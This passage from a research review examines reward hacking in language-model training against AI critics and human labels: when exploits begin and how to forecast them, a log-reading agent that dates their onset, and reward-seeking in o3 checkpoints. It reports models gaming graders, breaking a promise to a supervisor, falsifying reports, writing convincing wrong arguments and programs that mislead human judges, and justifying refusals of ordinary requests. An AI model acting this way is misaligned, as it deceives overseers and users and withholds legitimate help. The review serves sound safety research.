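- self-praise, such as a final sentence declaring that the answer meets the user's needs
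- a rigid format, such as exactly three headed sections

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the other two (warm tone on VerInstruct and rigid format on HealthBench), the reward and the clean score stayed fairly close together throughout training. The researchers suspect that the policy rarely produced those features on those tasks and would have needed much longer to exploit them.

### Dating the onset

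Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the first training step at which two measurements both pass their thresholds. One is the average gap between the reward and the clean score. This gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, so a gap of 0.10 means 20% of answers earn it. The other is the share of high-scoring answers (reward of at least 0.99) in which a fixed text-matching rule detects the feature. Any single threshold would be arbitrary, so the researchers pair each of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) with each of four for the share (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They take the most common of the 12 resulting dates as the onset and report the earliest and latest as a range.

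The definition marks when the habit has spread to roughly a fifth of the answers, whether or not the clean score falls. Quality may have peaked before or after that point.

| Dataset | Feature | Onset (step) | Range | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | specific words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | specific words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
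| VerInstruct | rigid format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The researchers call the ease with which training finds a flaw its discoverability. They explain it by how often the rewarded feature already accompanies good answers, measured with an odds ratio. They calculated this ratio from only the first 60 training steps, before any hacking, and counted an answer as good if its clean score was above 0.5.

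Suppose 100 early answers are good and 300 are poor, and a self-praising sentence appears in 20 of the good answers and 100 of the poor ones. The odds of self-praise are 20 to 80, or 0.25, among good answers and 100 to 200, or 0.5, among poor ones. The odds ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, close to the measured values for self-praise. A ratio above 1 would mean the feature was more common in good answers.

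In 13 of the 15 possible pairs of the six runs, the run with the lower odds ratio had the later onset. A plausible explanation is that when a feature tends to come with poor answers, its bonus comes with a lower clean score, so an answer that has the feature gains less over other answers.

The evidence for the link is thinner than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship holds at every bonus size, but their figures don't support this. At both new sizes, specific words on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than rigid format on VerInstruct (0.79 against 0.88, and 0.87 against 0.95). The words should therefore have had a later onset, but their onset was much earlier (step 133 against 316, and step 70 against 262). The difference in datasets may explain the mismatch. Within each dataset, the order in the table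 fits the relationship perfectly, but each dataset has only three runs.

The odds ratio also doesn't measure how common a feature is. A feature that appears in one answer in 10,000 can have the same odds ratio as one that appears in half of all answers, but training has far fewer chances to reward it.

### How fast a habit spreads, and what it costs

In five of the six runs, the habit became at least 40% more frequent within 100 steps after the onset. The researchers call the speed of this increase exploitability. The exception was rigid format on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% of answers to 30%.

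Wang and colleagues argue that the format spread slowly because it is difficult to produce. When they asked the untrained policy to produce each feature in 300 trials, it produced the specific words every time, the warm tone in 98.7% of trials and self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. The policy could clearly produce the format, though, and the explanation rests on a single slow run.

The researchers also point out that the format spread at the same speed whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, as one would expect if difficulty determined the speed. But their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), could produce the same result. GRPO compares several answers to one prompt. In its standard form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group earns the bonus and the clean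 scores are all equal, the division cancels the size of the bonus, so the answer gets the same push at 0.3 as at 1.0.

To measure how much the hacking reduced performance, the researchers tested the finished policies without the bonus. They used IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, for the policies trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench for the rest.

| Reward during training | IFBench | HealthBench |
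|---|---|---|
| none (untrained policy) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| bonus for rigid format | 27.3 | no hacking |
| bonus for warm tone | no hacking | 43.2 |

Self-praise had the latest onset and did the most damage on both datasets, so a flaw with a late onset isn't necessarily mild. On HealthBench, the policies that learned the specific words or the warm tone still beat the untrained policy, but they lost most of the gain that clean training produced. Scores on Arena-Hard, which tests general ability, didn't fall consistently. The researchers suspect that the model that judges Arena-Hard also gave higher scores for some of the habits.

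### Looking for the onset in training logs

A developer with an ordinary critic has no clean score to compare with the reward. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent, a language model with tools, to date the onset from the logs that any training run produces. The agent can see the step, prompt, rubric, answer and total reward, but not the clean score or the bonus. It can open any part of the log, run calculations and keep notes on its hypotheses. In successful cases, it compared early answers with late ones, picked out a suspicious feature, measured its frequency at several steps, and then searched more closely where the frequency rose.

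The agent, running on Qwen3.5-plus, gave dates that were off by 120 steps in total over the six runs, or 20 on average. The format run, where the change was gradual, accounted for 82 of those steps, but its date was still within the range of plausible onsets. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, was off by 198 to 420 steps in total on the same logs, depending on the model behind it. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs, and letting it see the reward didn't help.

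The agent was better at estimating when a habit began than at identifying the habit. On HealthBench with the bonus for a warm tone, it came within seven steps of the onset but wrongly blamed padding with remarks about the answer itself. A developer who acted on that diagnosis might have left the real flaw in place. All six runs contained hacking, so the test doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent also worked from complete logs after training, so it could compare any step with the final answers. A developer trying to stop a run in time would have only the logs up to that point.

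### Predicting the first exploit

Lyu and colleagues, who found that training could exploit the more accurate of two related critics more often, looked for a way to make the prediction before training starts. Their reasoning is that training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the critic accepts it. They combine the two rates into a measure called exposure:

$$\text{exposure}=N\times p\times f$$

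N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow a given pattern, and f is the share of problems on which the critic wrongly accepts that pattern. Exposure is the expected number of rewards per step, at the start of training, for answers that follow the pattern.

In one run, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers merely claimed that the model had analysed the problem with "advanced algorithms" and that the answer was correct. The critic accepted this on 61% of problems. Another 0.59% claimed that a proof would follow from certain theorems, and the critic accepted this on 90%. With 256 answers per step, the critic would at first accept an average of 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 answers per step that cited algorithms and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4 that cited theorems. Training exploited the claim about algorithms first, at step 60, although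 the critic was more likely to accept the claim about theorems.

The critics' flaws were natural, but Lyu and colleagues planted the 14 answer patterns under study in the starting policy. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, followed any of these patterns, too few for training to reinforce. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers to mathematics problems, after replacing between 0.3% and 4% of those answers with examples of each pattern. They varied the rates so that every pattern was rare in some runs and common in others.

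They then trained against seven critics in 36 main runs of 300 steps each. They counted a pattern as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the critic's acceptance rate would have been right in six of those runs, and predictions based only on how often the policy produced each pattern would have been right in two.

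Exposure also predicts the timing. Each pattern had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset, so a pattern that collects them twice as fast should reach its onset in about half the time. The researchers fitted the formula

$$\log t = 5.64-1.03\,\log(\text{exposure})$$

where t is the step of the onset and the logarithms are natural. An exposure of 2 gives an onset around step 140 and an exposure of 4 around step 70. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 was exploited in the main runs.

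In a stronger test, the researchers recorded their predictions before ten further runs. In six of them, they planted only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors predicted different patterns. Exposure predicted the correct pattern in all six. In the other four, a program rejected one known pattern, as a developer might do after discovering it. In three of these, exposure correctly predicted which pattern training would exploit instead. In the two runs where the program blocked the pattern that training had previously exploited, the first exploit came only 10 and 20 steps later than before. In all nine runs where exposure predicted the correct pattern, the exploit also began within the predicted window, though the windows were wide. For example, the predicted onset for the run with the boast about algorithms was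 step 82, with a window from 44 to 153.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO accounts for much of this. If the critic accepts a share q of the eight answers to a prompt, each accepted answer gets a push of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

When the critic accepts two of the eight attempts, the push toward each accepted one is 1.62, compared with 0.72 when it accepts five. Training therefore reinforces an accepted exploit more strongly on a hard problem, where most honest attempts fail, than on an easy one, where correct answers earn the same reward.

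Exposure predicts only which pattern the model exploits first. In four of the runs with two planted patterns, the model first exploited the pattern that the critic accepted less often, and in three of those four it had switched to the other pattern by step 300. Once most answers follow the first pattern, the average reward in a group is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a pattern that the critic accepts more often can still become more common.

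A forecast like this needs a list of candidate patterns, and the researchers used 14 that others had already published. Their policy was small and trained only on mathematics. Planting patterns also makes the timing weak evidence of how soon an exploit would appear naturally. The three main runs without planted patterns had no exploitation in 300 steps.

### Policies that act on beliefs about graders

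In these experiments, a policy finds a critic's flaws by chance. A run of 300 steps with 256 answers each produces 76,800 answers, so a pattern with a probability of one in 100,000 will probably appear at most once. That is too rare for training to make the pattern common, no matter how readily the critic would accept it.

This changes if the policy has already learned something about what graders like and writes accordingly. Suppose this raises the pattern's frequency from one in 100,000 to one in 100. If the critic accepts the pattern 80% of the time, the pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.8 = 2.0, just above the level at which exploitation began in Lyu and colleagues' main runs.

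In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research tested whether models act on such ideas. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Their summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

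The researchers taught models about a grader's preferences by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals that described the grader as having those preferences. Putting a preference in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and respond to that. Most of the preferences concerned trivial matters of Python style, such as whether to build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a list comprehension.

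Each set of documents also gave someone else the opposite preference. Otherwise, a model taught that graders like comprehensions might assume users do too, and write them to please users. One copy of the model learned that the grader wanted comprehensions and users wanted loops, and another learned the reverse. The grader gap is the difference between how often the first copy writes comprehensions and how often the second does. If the first writes them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points. A model that followed users would have a negative gap. In other versions, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law took the place of the users.

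To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to favour the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, though the model trained to favour users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four coding tests. They also tried it on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. This training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

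They then examined four checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3, in a run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three opponents, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers considered other explanations, such as later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, but none adequately explained the increase.

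Another experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
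|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it had read any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise nearly as often as it did when it believed that graders reward finishing, so that belief changed its behaviour little. Believing that graders reward honesty changed it a lot. In a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

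These results bear on critics only indirectly, because the grader in the documents was a fictional program for marking code and the researchers supplied the beliefs about it. Nobody measured whether a policy with its own beliefs finds a real critic's flaws sooner than one that relies on chance. If it does, a policy that develops such beliefs during training may start producing patterns it almost never produced before, and a forecast based on what the starting policy tends to produce could be too optimistic. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether a policy found a flaw by chance or by reasoning from its beliefs. Liu and colleagues' policy, which learned to persuade its critic that refusals were right, could have found that trick either way.

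Reading a policy's written reasoning would settle only some cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints mentioned graders in their reasoning in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so at least some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

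## Is the drift milder or worse than with reward models trained on human judgments?

An AI critic that judges every answer by the same standard might be harder to exploit than a reward model trained on thousands of hurried human choices, or easier, because its mistakes never vary. Testing this would require training the same starting policy on both kinds of feedback, applying the same optimization pressure to each, and measuring quality with something that supplied neither reward.

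### Why comparing finished policies isn't enough

Comparing two finished policies can't show how each would change with more training. Suppose quality follows d(α − βd), the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. In this invented example, α and β are 1 and 0.2 for a policy trained on human labels, 0.8 and 0.1 for one trained against critic A, and 1.4 and 0.4 for one trained against critic B.

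| Distance d | Human labels | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

The three policies tie at a distance of 2. With more training, the policy trained with critic A keeps improving, while the one trained with critic B ends up worse than the model it started from.

Equal KL penalties don't guarantee equal optimization pressure either. Training subtracts the penalty from the score, so its effect depends on how widely the scores vary. If one reward source's scores are twice as spread out, the same penalty restrains the policy only half as much. A fair test would compare policies at equal KL divergence, or plot the whole curve against KL divergence for each.

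The answer depends partly on how quality is measured. If the same model provides both the reward and the final evaluation, the evaluation will miss the same faults that the reward missed during training.

### Noisy labels and consistent ones

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used a similar design in *AlpacaFarm* for a different purpose. They wanted a cheap simulator of human feedback, so that researchers could develop training methods on AI labels and then repeat only the best ones with people. To be useful, the simulator had to reproduce the ways training on human labels goes wrong, including overoptimization.

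They fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 instructions, sampled pairs of its answers to another 10,000, and collected a choice between the two answers in each pair from three sources:

- crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test
- GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt
- a pool of 13 simulated annotators, made from GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003, with a quarter of the choices flipped at random

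They trained a reward model on each set of labels and optimized policies against it, using reinforcement learning, best-of-n sampling, and a method that fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n answers. They measured quality as the share of 805 test instructions on which a judge preferred the policy's answer to Davinci003's. People judged the policies trained on human labels, the pool (without the flips) judged those trained on the pool's labels, and GPT-4 judged those trained on its own.

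With both human labels and the pool's labels, win rates rose and then fell as the policies earned more reward. With the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates didn't fall, and picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than reinforcement learning, which contradicted the results with people.

Dubois and colleagues suspected that label noise explained much of the difference. In their measurements, one annotation disagreed with the majority of three others from the same source 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for GPT-4. A reward model trained on inconsistent labels makes more errors, which training can then exploit.

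A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that each pair has a right answer and that every annotation misses it independently with the same probability e. A majority of three then misses it with probability 3e² − 2e³. Disagreement of 0.35 implies an e of about 0.27, and disagreement of 0.1 implies about 0.08. Learning from labels with this error rate takes roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

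times as many examples as learning from perfect ones, because wrong labels cancel part of the signal from right ones. The factor is about 4.7 for people and 1.4 for GPT-4. So the 10,000 human labels were worth about 2,100 perfect ones, and GPT-4's were worth about 7,000. Gao and colleagues found that more labels reduce overoptimization, so a gap of this size could plausibly delay the peak. The assumption is crude, since some pairs are much harder to judge than others. The "right answer" is also only what most annotators of that kind would choose, so the calculation measures how faithfully the labels record GPT-4's opinion, not how good that opinion is.

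To test the noise hypothesis, the researchers selected answers by best-of-n using AI labels from GPT-4 and from the pool, with and without random flips. As n grew, win rates kept rising with the original labels but eventually fell when some labels were flipped. In another series, the researchers flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels, and win rates declined only at 25% and above.

The simulation is good evidence that random labelling errors alone can cause overoptimization, but weaker evidence that they caused the decline with human labels. The researchers chose a 25% error rate because it was the smallest they tried that produced a decline, so the simulator resembles the human curve partly by design. Human labels also reflect more than random error. One rater may prefer detail and another brevity, and both may overrate a confident tone.

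### When the labeller is also the judge

Besides low noise, another possible reason win rates never fell with the GPT-4 prompt is that GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results. If GPT-4 overrates answers with bullet points, for example, the reward model learns to do the same, the policy uses more bullet points, and GPT-4 counts the result as an improvement. The resulting decline in quality would never show up in the win-rate curve.

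The human curve has the same limitation, because people supplied both the labels and the verdicts. A fall in either curve can reveal only errors that the reward model makes and its labeller doesn't. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can copy GPT-4's judgments more easily than a crowd's, but not which judgments are better to copy.

Dubois and colleagues found evidence of such shared preferences. Their simulated annotators favoured answers from the model they were built on. Both people and simulated annotators favoured answers with lists, and people preferred the longer answer in 62% of pairs, compared with 64% for the simulated annotators.

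One comparison did use an outside judge of the AI-trained policies. Human raters compared answers from several policies with Davinci003's.

| Labels used in reinforcement learning | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| human | 55% |
| single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| none (starting policy) | 44% |
| simulated pool with random flips | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced a real improvement, about half as large as the one from human labels. The five-point gap is about twice its standard error, so it probably isn't due to chance, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The human-trained policy also had an advantage because its judges were similar to the people whose labels it was trained on. The last row supports the noise hypothesis, since noisy AI labels produced no improvement while consistent ones did. However, the pool also included models weaker than GPT-4, so noise may not be the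 only cause.

These figures don't show whether the GPT-4-trained policy would have declined later. The researchers took it from step 30 of reinforcement learning, while performance in their experiments usually peaked after 40 to 80 of the 390 steps. To detect a decline, they would have needed people to judge its answers from later steps too. The optimization pressure also differed between the runs, because the researchers tuned each set-up separately and used a KL penalty weight of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones.

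Judging by the length of their answers, the policies trained on human and simulated labels may have drifted in different ways. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, the average was 683 at step 40, 624 at step 80 and 496 at step 200. Answers became shorter again after the early peak in performance, so ever-increasing length can't explain the decline. With simulated labels, the average rose from 638 at step 20 to 863 at step 80, although the weaker KL penalty may be partly responsible.

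### Ratings that fell late in training

Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare models from several stages of training. The crowdworkers talked to two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which express wins and losses as a single number, as in chess. The ratings cover 24 snapshots and are based on 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness.

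The policy trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness got lower harmlessness ratings late in training. So did a policy trained only to be helpful, probably because it became more willing to answer dangerous requests. The policies trained on AI labels for harmlessness were rated very harmless without losing much helpfulness, and at any given level of helpfulness they were less harmful than the human-trained ones.

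The comparison doesn't establish that AI labels cause less drift, because it favoured them in several ways. The human labellers had rewarded evasive replies, but the judges, a different group of crowdworkers with new instructions, marked such replies down. The critic applied principles that the researchers wrote when they already wanted to eliminate evasiveness.

The starting points also differed. The policies trained on human judgments began as a plain language model, while those trained on AI labels had already been through the preparatory rewriting stage.

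A second measure in the same paper gave a different result. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to predict how harmful a person would rate a conversation, from 0 to 4, and applied it to replies to 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, the human-trained helpful and harmless policy and the AI-labelled policies all became less harmful as training went on. A stock refusal scores well here because it does no harm, but it loses to a thoughtful reply in a head-to-head comparison.

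The late drop in the Elo ratings is therefore mostly evidence about outdated labels. The policies trained on AI labels also drifted when over-trained, becoming harsher and giving more stock reassurances, and harmlessness ratings may not reflect needless reassurance.

### Two kinds of feedback, one stopping point

Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback under more closely matched conditions. They fitted one reward model to human labels and another to AI labels, trained the same starting policy against each with the same algorithm, and had people judge the results. Because the trained policies wrote longer answers, the researchers also estimated win rates for answers of equal length.

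| Comparison | Summaries | Adjusted for length | Helpful dialogue | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels against starting policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels against starting policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels against human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

On the harmless dialogue task, people rated each reply separately. They judged 64% of the starting policy's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the one trained on AI labels. Refusals also count as harmless, so the AI-trained policy's higher score doesn't show that its replies were more useful.

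None of these experiments varied the optimization pressure. For each policy, the researchers picked four checkpoints with high rewards, had a language model compare their answers with the starting policy's, read a dozen answers themselves, and kept the best checkpoint. This is sensible, but it tends to discard a policy that has passed its peak. The tie between the two kinds of feedback therefore applies to developers who stop training at a good point.

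The policies trained on human labels and on AI labels both showed small signs of drift. Their summaries often ended with superfluous full stops or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and removed the extra characters before people saw the summaries. The human-trained policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author. The AI-trained one wrote more run-on sentences, and several of its summaries ended with "How do I get over this?" when the original post didn't ask that. But when people rated 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, the differences between the two policies weren't statistically significant.

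The reward models fitted to AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those fitted to human labels. They picked the answer that people preferred in 74.2% of pairs of summaries, compared with 79.3%, and in 67.8% of helpful dialogues, compared with 76.0%. The finished policies were still equally good. Some of the AI labels' disagreements with people may have been harmless or even correct, but this test counts every departure from a human choice as an error.

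A further experiment compared two ways of using an AI critic to train a policy to write summaries. The critic was a small model, the same size as the policy. In one run it labelled pairs of summaries to train a reward model, and in the other it scored each of the policy's summaries directly. People preferred the directly trained policy to the starting one 74% of the time, compared with 68% for the policy trained through a reward model. When the two trained policies were compared with each other, people preferred the directly trained one 60% of the time, or 56% after adjustment for length.

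The researchers attribute direct scoring's advantage to avoiding a separate reward model, which copies the critic imperfectly and becomes outdated as the policy changes. The advantage may also come from scoring one answer at a time, which removes errors caused by the order of the answers. When the researchers swapped the order of two summaries, this small critic still chose the same position 56% of the time, so many of its comparisons depended on order rather than quality. Direct scoring did better at the chosen stopping point, but the experiment doesn't show how the two policies would have fared with much longer training.

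### Errors that people make repeatedly

People share some of the same mistakes, and training can exploit these just as it exploits a critic's bias. The argument for AI critics has so far left this out by treating human error as mostly noise. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training exploits human mistakes, using tasks where they could check the right answer independently.

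In the first task, a policy read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the second task, the policy wrote short programs. There were too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, imitating how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The full set of tests determined whether a program was correct.

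The researchers then recruited 35 people to judge the arguments, with three minutes for each, and 10 programming students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers.

| Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reward model for general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

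Training raised overall human approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. The judges worked at least as hard after training. They used the full three minutes on the arguments, and they spent slightly more time on programs from the trained policy and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The policies learned to make errors harder to notice. Before training, a policy defending a wrong answer might contradict itself or quote irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge wrote. When the researchers trained on the true reward instead, correctness improved and the policy misled people far less often. This suggests that the misleading behavior came from the imperfect rewards, not from reinforcement learning itself.

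Wen and colleagues didn't train a policy against an AI critic, so they can't show whether human or AI judgments would produce a more misleading policy. But their results suggest that human judgments are biased as well as noisy, so bias isn't unique to AI critics. Randomly flipped labels wouldn't teach a policy to write more convincing arguments for wrong answers. To learn that, the policy needs judges who share weaknesses, such as trusting arguments that quote statistics.

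The results also show that human evaluation can conceal a decline, as GPT-4's verdicts did in the AlpacaFarm experiment. If the researchers had measured only approval, all three trained policies would have looked like successes. A developer who spot-checks outputs may not notice either, because the policy has learned to produce errors that people tend to miss. AI critics sometimes allow failures that are much worse but easier to discover. Zhao and colleagues' critic gave full marks to answers containing only the words "Thought Process:", which a person would reject at a glance.

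### Checklists against reward models

More recently, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) compared several ways of choosing the better of two answers, keeping the starting policy, the instructions and the training method the same. The policy was a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, and the critic was one with 72 billion.

Their own method gives every instruction a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. The large model writes the checklist by looking at several answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The critic scores each answer on each requirement 25 times, from 0 to 100, and the method averages the scores. Where code can check a requirement, such as whether a text contains a certain word, the method also runs a small program. The answer with the higher weighted average across requirements wins, and the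 policy trains by DPO on the pairs with the clearest differences.

For comparison, the researchers used two well-regarded reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, to choose the winners. They also tried the same large critic with general instructions and no checklist.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
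| critic with checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| critic without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |

The first three benchmarks test how well a model follows precise requirements, and the last two test general requests. Only the critic with checklists improved the policy on all five. Skywork did better on both general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, though that margin is about half as wide in the length-corrected version.

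Training against the critic without checklists left the policy worse than it started on every benchmark, although the critic was the same model as the one with checklists. The critic's instructions therefore mattered more than the choice between an AI critic and a reward model. Without a checklist, the critic gave 100 to both a correct Spanish translation of a greeting and a jumble of fragments from several languages. With a checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. Skywork, a reward model, had the opposite fault, giving 33 and 8 to two good sentences containing the word "dense". A critic that can't tell good answers from bad gives training no guidance, and a reward model that scores equally good answers differently rewards features that don't matter.

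The experiment doesn't measure drift, because it uses a single DPO setting and fixes the preference pairs before training begins. Early on, though, policies trained on checklists sometimes hacked the reward by producing a general overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers added a requirement to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, that the answer address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

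As in Google's experiment, accuracy was a poor guide to usefulness. On RewardBench, which tests how often a scoring method picks the better of two answers, the checklists were less accurate than Skywork in every category for which the paper gives both scores. On safety they scored 71.4 against Skywork's 93.0, and the researchers warn that their method does not replace safety training. The reward models also represent human judgment only approximately, since public preference datasets often include labels from AI systems.

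### Where each is likely to drift less

The case for AI critics is strongest when labels are scarce. By the rough calculation above, a developer would need about 3.3 times as many human labels as GPT-4 labels to give a reward model equally clean information. This advantage shrinks as the number of labels grows, because more labels average out noise but not bias. A developer with a very large set of careful human labels may therefore see less drift than one who relies on a critic. Biases that people and the critic share would remain either way.

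Critics also have an advantage when the developer's standards change or when a bad habit appears that someone can describe, because a new instruction may be enough to fix the problem, as Viswanathan's team found with the overviews. But a developer can only correct faults that someone has noticed, and the new instruction can introduce others.

A reward model trained on human labels can score as many answers as training requires, just as an AI critic can, so unlimited queries alone don't make the critic more vulnerable. The difference appears when developers collect new labels on the policy's latest answers. If the policy has started giving empty answers, human labelers will reject them and the next reward model will learn to do the same, but a critic that accepts empty answers will pass its mistake on to the next reward model. New AI labels can therefore correct a reward model's errors in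 imitating the critic, but not the critic's own errors.

New human labels also fail when people can't see the fault. On long passages or complicated programs, hurried raters may approve the same persuasive errors in every round. In these cases, a critic with a reference answer or thorough tests could cause much less drift, since Wen's team found that an accurate reward largely prevented the problem. But a critic that must rely on the policy's argument may be as easy to persuade as the raters. Liu and colleagues' policy learned to justify refusing ordinary requests, and it deceived both its training critic and the stronger model that checked it.

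The danger is greatest when related models act as policy, critic and final judge. They may have learned from similar text and miss the same faults, so their agreement could be mistaken for confirmation. With direct scoring, a long run and no KL penalty, training can keep exploiting such a fault while every measurement improves. A reward model fitted to human labels is then probably safer if people can easily recognise bad answers. For short runs that developers stop early and check with human raters, the 2023 evidence gives little reason to expect a large difference.

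## What does the drift show about how well the critic understands human values?

If a policy learns to end every answer with needless reassurance, its critic has probably been overrating the reassurance. A critic can make this mistake even if it knows what a good answer looks like, so the drift alone doesn't show whether it has that knowledge.

In this section, we say a critic understands a value, such as honesty or brevity, if it can tell answers that respect the value from answers that don't and can explain the difference. This definition doesn't cover whether a model cares about the value.

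### Three explanations

Suppose a policy that answers cooking questions has learned to end each answer with "There are no silly questions, and you're doing wonderfully," and the critic scores the same answers higher with this line than without it.

The critic may lack the concept of empty praise. It rewards kind remarks whether or not they respond to something the user wrote.

The critic may instead understand the concept but have no reason to apply it, because its rubric covers only factual accuracy and friendly tone. The line is friendly, so the answer gets credit for tone.

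Finally, the critic may mark down empty praise in nearly every form that people and models ordinarily write, but still fail under selection. Over thousands of updates, the policy produces many wordings, and training reinforces the rare one that the critic misses.

All three would produce a rising score and falling quality, so the curves that Gao and colleagues measured can't distinguish them.

### How to tell them apart

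Three tests can help show how well the critic understands human values. In the no-rubric test, the critic compares the trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's without seeing the rubric. In the description test, someone describes the policy's habit to the critic and asks whether the habit makes an answer better or worse. In the stronger-critic test, a more capable model grades the same answers with the same rubric.

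| Explanation | No-rubric test | Description test | Stronger-critic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing concept | critic still prefers the trained policy | critic finds nothing wrong | credit for the habit stops, if the new critic has the concept |
| Unasked question | critic prefers the untrained policy | critic calls the habit a fault | credit for the habit continues |
| Failure under selection | critic may still prefer the trained policy | critic calls the habit a fault | credit becomes rarer, but more training may find another gap |

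The description test works because training selected the reassuring line for its score but did not optimize the description, which plainly states that the policy praises every user in the same words.

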